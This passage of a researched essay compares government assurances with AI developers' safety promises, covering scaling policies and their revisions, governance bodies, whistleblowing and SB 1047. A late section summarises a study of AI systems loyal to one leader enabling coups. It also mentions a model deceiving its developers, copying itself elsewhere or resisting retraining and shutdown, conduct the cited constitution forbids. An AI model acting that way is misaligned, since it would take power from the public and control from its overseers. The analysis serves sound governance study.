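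The executive had already departed from its own assurance about the law. When President Clinton signed it, he announced that prosecutors would apply it only to cruelty designed to appeal to a sexual interest, and nobody suggested that Stevens's dogfight videos fitted that description. Congress passed a narrower law on crush videos within the year, so the government lost little that it had claimed to want.

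American courts review laws that restrict speech more strictly than most other laws. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a case about detention before trial, the Supreme Court held that a law can't be struck down entirely just because it might operate unconstitutionally in some circumstances. *Stevens* therefore doesn't mean that judges will reject every broad power whose holder promises to use it carefully.

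### When a government says it has stopped

An assurance can also come after the alleged misconduct. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. According to his lawsuit, FBI agents there told him he was on the No Fly List, which bars people from flights to, from or over the United States. They questioned him about his mosque and offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. He refused, and did not get home until 2015. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him from the list. It then asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that nothing was left to decide. An official declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

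In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to end the case on that basis. Under the voluntary cessation rule, a defendant who stops the disputed conduct after being sued must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. Otherwise, the defendant could stop, get the case dismissed and then resume. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that this burden is formidable and applies to governments as much as to private defendants.

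The official's declaration did not meet the government's burden of proof. The government had promised not to relist Fikre based on what it already knew, but it hadn't ruled out relisting him if he attended the same mosque again or turned down another request to become an informant. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was unlawful, and the government could still try to prove later that its conduct would not recur. But the ruling sensibly puts the burden on the government, which knows why it listed him and what it plans to do.

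### What ministers tell Parliament

The British Parliament has to judge assurances before any abuse occurs, when it decides how much power to give ministers. The House of Lords committees that examine bills consider what a future government could do with a power, as they did when David Davis promised "technical changes", but they can only advise. The Lords voted to limit ministers to "necessary" changes under the Brexit bill Davis was defending, but in 2018 the House of Commons restored the looser word "appropriate".

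Such pressure had worked better in 2006. The government proposed a bill that would have let ministers rewrite almost any Act of Parliament by order, and the minister in charge, Jim Murphy, promised the Commons not to use it for highly controversial reforms. Committees in both houses examined the bill, critics called it the "Abolition of Parliament Bill", and the government agreed to narrow it. The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 allows ministers to use its main power only to reduce burdens. It rules out changes of "constitutional significance" and gives parliamentary committees a way to block an order. These limits took very little away from a minister who meant to keep Murphy's promise.

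A minister's words in Parliament can occasionally bind the government in court. In *Pepper v Hart* (1992), teachers at a private school paid reduced fees for their sons, and the tax authorities wanted to tax them on the average cost of a place. A minister had told the Commons in 1976 that the tax would cover only the small extra cost to the school. The Law Lords, then the country's highest court, found the statute ambiguous and followed the minister's explanation.

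The Law Lords were much less willing to let ministers' statements narrow a broad power. In *Spath Holme* (2000), a landlord challenged an order that capped rents, arguing that ministers had presented the power to Parliament as a way to fight inflation. They upheld the order. Lord Bingham thought such statements could limit a power only if a minister had categorically assured Parliament that the government would not use it in a given situation, an assurance he considered improbable. An ordinary statement of intent therefore gives people little protection in court, which is a good reason for the committees to insist on limits in the text.

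### Surveillance that nobody can see

Secret powers are harder to check, because a victim may never learn that officials have broken their word. Roman Zakharov, a Russian magazine editor, complained that phone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to every customer's calls. He had no proof that anyone had listened to his calls. The Russian government replied that he was therefore not a victim and that the law already required a judge's permission for each interception.

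In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia's law on phone interception breached Zakharov's right to private life. The Court let him challenge the law without proving that he had been intercepted, because people who suspected surveillance had no effective way under Russian law to find out or complain. Officers needed a judge's permission, but they did not have to show it to the phone company or anyone else before they listened. The rules also prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions, so an inspector could not have discovered the illegal ones. The Court considered such a system "particularly prone to abuse".

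This reasoning bears directly on the claim that something is already illegal. Russian law forbade listening without permission, but an officer could break the law without leaving a trace. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem with its usage policy, because it could not see what its military customers typed.

The European court sometimes presumes good faith. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it upheld a German law on secret surveillance and assumed, in the absence of evidence to the contrary, that officials were applying it properly. But the legislature had already set up an independent commission that could order officials to stop, and a parliamentary board that received regular reports.

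### When judges took officials at their word

Courts have been most willing to trust officials in wartime and on matters of national security. In 1940 a British regulation let the home secretary, Sir John Anderson, detain anyone whom he had "reasonable cause to believe" to have hostile associations. He used it to detain Robert Liversidge, who sued and asked for the reasons. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the Law Lords decided by four to one that Anderson did not have to give any. His good-faith belief that he had reasonable cause was enough. The majority pointed out that he might be relying on secret information, and that he had to answer to Parliament.

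Lord Atkin, who dissented, accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". He argued that "reasonable cause" was a limit that a court could test, and that the majority had turned it into a statement about the minister's state of mind. British judges later accepted his view. In 1980 Lord Diplock described the majority as "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

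In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged an American law that lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages to Americans. The US Supreme Court dismissed the challenge by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Zakharov would have lost under that rule. The plaintiffs objected that nobody would ever be able to bring a case. The majority answered that the government had to notify anyone it used the programme's evidence against in court, and that such a person could then challenge the programme.

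The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, had assured the justices that prosecutors told defendants when the programme had led investigators to the evidence against them. He appears to have believed it, but he later learned that prosecutors had not been doing so. They changed their practice after an argument inside the Justice Department, and first gave a defendant such notice in October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

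## What became of AI developers' promises to stop if their models became dangerous?

From 2023, the leading AI developers published promises about their own conduct that were far more detailed than most ministers' assurances to Parliament. They listed dangerous abilities their models might acquire and what they would do about each one. They also published most later revisions, so anyone can check which promises lasted.

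### How the promises worked

An if-then commitment has four parts:

1. The company names a threshold, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through building a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain protections in place, for instance against users who trick the model into helping them and against thieves who might copy it.
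4. If those protections aren't ready, the company delays the model's release, or stops developing it, until they are.

Without a promise to stop, a company could discover that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. In Holden Karnofsky's example for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer that can't protect such a model should not even store it.

Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped protections into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs. In the original promise, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the promise as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

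OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted similar policies. OpenAI rated each model's risks from low to critical, and would release a model only if its score was "'medium' or below" once protections were in place. A critical score would stop further development. Google DeepMind gave itself more flexibility by saying that if a model reached a warning level too early, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Those protocols could just be more precise tests. In 2024, around the time of an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies announced that they intended to have such frameworks before the next summit, in France in 2025.

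These promises were easy to make while models were far from the thresholds, and they brought immediate benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. The disadvantage would come later, when a pause might let a rival overtake the developer. This made the promises vulnerable to time inconsistency, like the government's announcement about the flood plain.

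### Early changes to the rules

In October 2024, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. It also changed the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement.

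In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It put that level's protections into effect the same month. It argued that someone trying to make a bioweapon was more likely to trick a public model than to get hold of a stolen one.

Each of these reasons is plausible, and a company that wanted to hide its lapses would not have published them. The policy also affected what Anthropic did, since the company says it built better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard. But Anthropic itself wrote the rule, judged how serious each lapse was and then rewrote the rule, so the policy was never a binding constraint. At most, changing it would do some damage to the company's reputation.

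### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

The clause itself in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more careful. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has done this, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to support that claim.

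OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This is a fair point, because a terrorist who can get instructions from one company's model gains little from a second company's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The clause could let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 20 percent. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 21 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met it, and its internal safety group can only make recommendations.

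The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is more valuable because it keeps OpenAI from lowering its standards quietly. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum. The timing may be a coincidence, but the company dropped a limit on itself while it was asking the Pentagon to keep two limits.

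Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if protections weren't ready, and instead made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

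| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the competitors' protections, and delay if necessary |
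| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments would make Anthropic delay in a close race against a careless competitor, yet the company gave that situation as its main reason for the change. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

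Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement (Anthropic 2026). Its tests had been much less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The federal government had done little about safety. The strictest protections might also be impossible for one company, since the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

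In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders had concluded the company broke its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what it had promised. It says it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels. By that account, it withdrew the commitment shortly before it would have applied, rather than violating it while it was in force. The ambiguity of the tests was partly new information, and a company can reasonably revise a rule it finds it can't apply. But anyone promising in 2023 to pause for safety could foresee that rivals might carry on, and a promise that lapses when they do gives the public little protection.

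In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thinks fit, a freedom every company has. Like the Pentagon's statement that it had no interest in mass surveillance, the clarification leaves the decision entirely to the party whose conduct is in question.

### What the compliance studies measured

It is harder to find out whether companies kept the promises they did not rewrite. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

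The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This protection matters most to an if-then commitment about theft.

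A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and a company might sensibly keep its security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop their own models, and Apple had been a signatory for only about five months. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same things without promising to. The 53 percent is therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can check than of how often companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should report how they meet each commitment in a way that others can verify.

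The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more of what companies do but relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
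| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

A company with a poor grade could object to several features of this method. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or is an average of very different grades. Four of the five lowest-ranked companies didn't return the survey, so they may have missed credit for unpublished work. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures its opinions on policy more than its safety practices.

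These objections matter less for the Index's finding about promises to pause, because anyone can check it against the companies' documents. The Index found that its four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Several of the lower-ranked companies had published no safety framework and so had no such pledge to weaken. Judging companies only by whether they weakened their pledges would therefore favor those that never made any.

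### Offers to stop if everyone stops

As AI companies withdrew their promises to stop unilaterally, some offered to do so jointly. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the leading laboratories would have to take part and that each would need a credible way to show it had slowed down. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's argument, a laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

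OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause within days of Anthropic doing so, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has said he would support one too. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company offered to pause first. The proposals also did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

In July, employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the petition and that the company endorsed it. The petition asked only for the means to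 slow down, so signing it did not commit anyone to doing so.

By early September, Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called them a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Later that month, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two required agreement from others.

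### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and its protection from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

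In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four, if the company kept it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had argued in September for gaining "an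 extra year or two". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks development should stop altogether, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer left him almost speechless.

These estimates concern only when dangerous abilities will arrive. Six weeks of security work could still prevent a theft, even if progress slowed by just two days. The estimates do suggest that the delay set Anthropic back less than Amodei implied. Outsiders also can't easily tell what the company would have done otherwise. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to other work, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public lie.

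The delay shows that a company can act alone without having promised to, but Amodei did not promise to act alone again. He wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023 the trigger for a pause was a missing protection, which an outsider might have been able to check, but by November 2026 it was a change in the company's beliefs.

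### Can a promise that depends on rivals bind anyone?

A company that makes its promise to stop depend on its rivals may sound willing to stop without ever having to. If five other developers each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a pause, and decided independently, the chance that all five would agree would be only about 33 percent. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead is also unlikely to apply often, since Amodei says the leading companies are seldom far apart. The commitment would end when the company stopped believing that it had "a significant lead", and outsiders could not easily dispute that belief.

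But a company may sincerely want everyone to stop and still have good reason not to stop alone. Suppose two companies value the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 10 | 0 |
| Company continues | 8 | 4 |

Each company does best by stopping if its rival stops and by continuing if its rival continues. "We will stop if you do" is then an honest description of its interests, and two such companies could both stop if each could check on the other. If the payoff for continuing while the rival stops were 12 instead of 8, a company would gain most by making the same offer and then cheating. The rival can't tell from the offer alone which kind of company is making it.

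A company's conditional offer to pause is more credible if the company helps make the condition achievable. A company that hoped never to stop would prefer that a slowdown remain impossible to verify. Anthropic has begun to admit the outside evaluators whom Amodei considers essential to verifying any slowdown, which is the best evidence that its offer is sincere. But it could define the condition more fully, for instance by naming the companies that would have to join and the test that would trigger a pause.

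The argument against stopping alone also depends on a company's opinion of itself. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with an example in which AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60 percent if somebody else does. If those figures were right, Anthropic would be wrong to leave the race. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will stop. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of Anthropic's view of its own record, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

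Lifland and his colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the problem of rivals. They want AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. On this view, moving first makes others more likely to follow. Ending the pause if nobody follows also limits how much the company or country that went first loses.

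Competition law gives companies another reason to avoid a joint promise. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models might count as one. Good motives are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, and companies are generally free to lobby for one together.

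Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for companies that have withdrawn their promises. It restricts agreements between competitors, so it doesn't normally stop a company from deciding on its own to hold back a dangerous model, or from letting an independent body judge whether the model is safe. A company could also promise a fixed minimum delay whatever its rivals do, and a longer one if they join. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies regardless of what its rivals do, but the company adopted it as an experiment and can end it on its own.

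## Have AI developers accepted laws and internal rules that bind their own leaders?

Unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, some limits on AI developers are enforced by a body that the company's leaders don't control, such as an independent board, a court or a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave an independent body some power over their leaders before any law required it. Of the two bodies, only OpenAI's board is known to have used that power against a chief executive.

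### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, it left the non-profit's board in charge, with the power to dismiss the chief executive. In June 2023 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, why people should trust him. He answered that nobody should have to trust one person. "The board can fire me", he said, adding that he thought this was important.

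OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected at the time to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him had left the board. A law firm that investigated the firing later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

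OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not use it without destroying the company. In Myerson's model, a leader keeps his word because his captains will desert him if he cheats. At OpenAI, the staff threatened to desert the board instead. They may have been right about Altman, since the directors explained themselves badly, but the episode shows that the power to dismiss a leader does little to constrain him if the staff and the main investor will follow him out.

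### What two attorneys general kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under the plan, OpenAI's non-profit would have lost control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can sue over the misuse of a charity's assets, objected. OpenAI dropped the change of control in May 2025 and completed the restructuring in October.

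Under the final terms, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company, but it appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A foundation safety committee can halt a model's release. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms, which makes them binding, unlike the company's own safety framework.

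The weak point in OpenAI's structure is the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. When OpenAI restructured, every director of the company, including Altman, also sat on the foundation's board. Only the chair of the safety committee sat on the foundation's board alone, though OpenAI agreed to add a second foundation-only director within a year. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to stop its executives from overruling its internal safety group.

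### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic gave the equivalent power to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would have five members with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors and ultimately a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board.

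The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on its seats being filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) analyzed the company's certificate of incorporation in early October. The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, which it had the power to do, Amodei had the deciding vote on a board that exists partly to supervise him.

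Stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if enough of them agree. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required supermajority rises over time because of "the increasing need for commitment" as the technology grows more powerful. This is a sensible response to a shift in power, but outsiders cannot easily check the thresholds because the trust agreement is not public. An automated fact check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the general threshold from November 2024 as 85 percent, with a separate threshold of 75 percent for the founders' stock.

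Anthropic redesigned these arrangements for its stock market listing. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust keeps the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A new company belonging to the seven co-founders receives a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that this percentage stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. The founders' share lapses only if the number of co-founders in their company stays below three for 90 days.

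A good argument for this is that ordinary investors might press Anthropic to release models sooner, and the founders can now outvote them. But the same voting power protects the founders from investors who think they are being reckless. The filing justifies this power by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). That is an appeal to character, much like Emil Michael's request that Anthropic trust the military.

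Anthropic's founders can now overrule the trust if employees agree, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Employees will hold a special class of stock that votes only on limited matters, and the founders are not eligible for it. On this reading, the trust still constrains the founders because they cannot overrule it alone. The strength of that constraint depends on whether Anthropic's staff would ever side with the trustees against the founders, and in OpenAI's case the staff sided overwhelmingly with Altman.

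*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees can remove directors but have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their chair runs a global health charity, and the others are a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's experts still gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the highest grade of the nine companies. OpenAI received a C. Google DeepMind received a C−, partly because it is unclear which of its internal bodies could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

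### Freedom to speak about one's employer

Trustees and regulators can act only on what they know, and much of that has to come from employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

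Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents containing such powers, including some he had signed. OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement promise, said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged this, said the company was removing the terms, and promised not to enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern.

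Both companies made these corrections after outsiders exposed the terms, and either could in principle have reversed them later. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, made part of the change legally binding. Developers may not stop employees who work on catastrophic risks from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. An employee can sue over a breach. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

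The law does not protect everyone who may notice something wrong, and it protects reports to officials more than remarks to the press. Meta, for instance, has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even when staff are allowed to raise concerns, nobody is obliged to listen. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before some of those models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

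### A model trained to refuse its maker

The most drastic misconduct a developer's leaders could commit is to use its models to take power for themselves. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them, but that AI systems could replace those people and be loyal to one person. They think the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a takeover.

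Anthropic has adopted one recommended safeguard, a rule against helping with illegitimate attempts to seize power. The rule is in the constitution for Claude, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train the model's values. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic". To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is gained through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold it to account, and whether its holders act openly. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few acts, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

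Anthropic wants Claude to stop helping and become passive if the company's official decision-makers engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive them, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining and shutdown. Anthropic reasons that a model may be wrong about who is behaving badly, and that a model that fights its developers whenever it judges this to be justified would be dangerous in itself.

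Anthropic's leaders could therefore respond to a refusal by retraining Claude until it complied. The constitution also covers only the models that Anthropic offers for general use, and the company can rewrite it. So the rule does not bind Anthropic as a whole. It does hinder a single executive acting in secret, who would need either colleagues to help retrain the model or a version without the rule.

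No developer appears to have adopted the full list of safeguards from *AI-Enabled Coups*.

| Recommendation to developers | What developers have done |
|---|---|
| Forbid models to assist a coup | Anthropic has an explicit rule that covers requests from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent document, rules out uses such as mass surveillance and the erosion of civic participation |
| Have independent groups test whether models obey such rules | Several companies use outside testers, though mainly for other dangers |
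| Audit models for secret loyalties | No company is known to have committed to this as a routine check on its own leaders |
| Secure models even against senior executives | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025 |
| Share information about models and their rules | Anthropic and OpenAI publish the documents that describe intended behaviour |
| Share capabilities with several independent parties | Companies sell access widely, but keep their newest models to themselves for a time |

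Most of the gaps are in safeguards that would specifically restrain executives. The study acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But it argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support them now, much as political parties have reason to want a court in place before a close election.

### When a promise became a bill

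In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made some of the companies' promises compulsory for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By then most of the leading developers had signed both the Biden administration's commitments and those of the Seoul summit, and much of what the bill required was already in those commitments.

| What companies had promised | What SB 1047 would have required |
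|---|---|
| To test models for dangerous abilities before release | To test them, keep records and hire an outside auditor every year |
| To protect model weights from theft | To protect them, and to be able to shut the model down |
| Not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks stayed above thresholds that the company had set | Not to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm |
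| To report publicly on safety | To report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules about national security should come from the federal government. Meta objected that developers who publish their models for anyone to modify could be liable for what others did with them. Anthropic at first asked for changes so that the state would not penalise companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, or create a new agency that might write bad technical rules. After amendments addressed some of these concerns, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

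In their letters, the companies said little against the tests themselves. The bill would have changed who judged the result. Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own threshold and decided whether a model had crossed it, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue and a court decide what risk was unreasonable. For a violation that caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. An honest developer could fairly worry about how a jury would interpret "unreasonable" after a disaster. The argument that the federal government should act instead was also reasonable, but no federal bill was close to passing, so in practice waiting for one meant having no rule.

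Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost rather than their use, so it might not cover a smaller model used in a hospital or a power grid.

### The laws that passed

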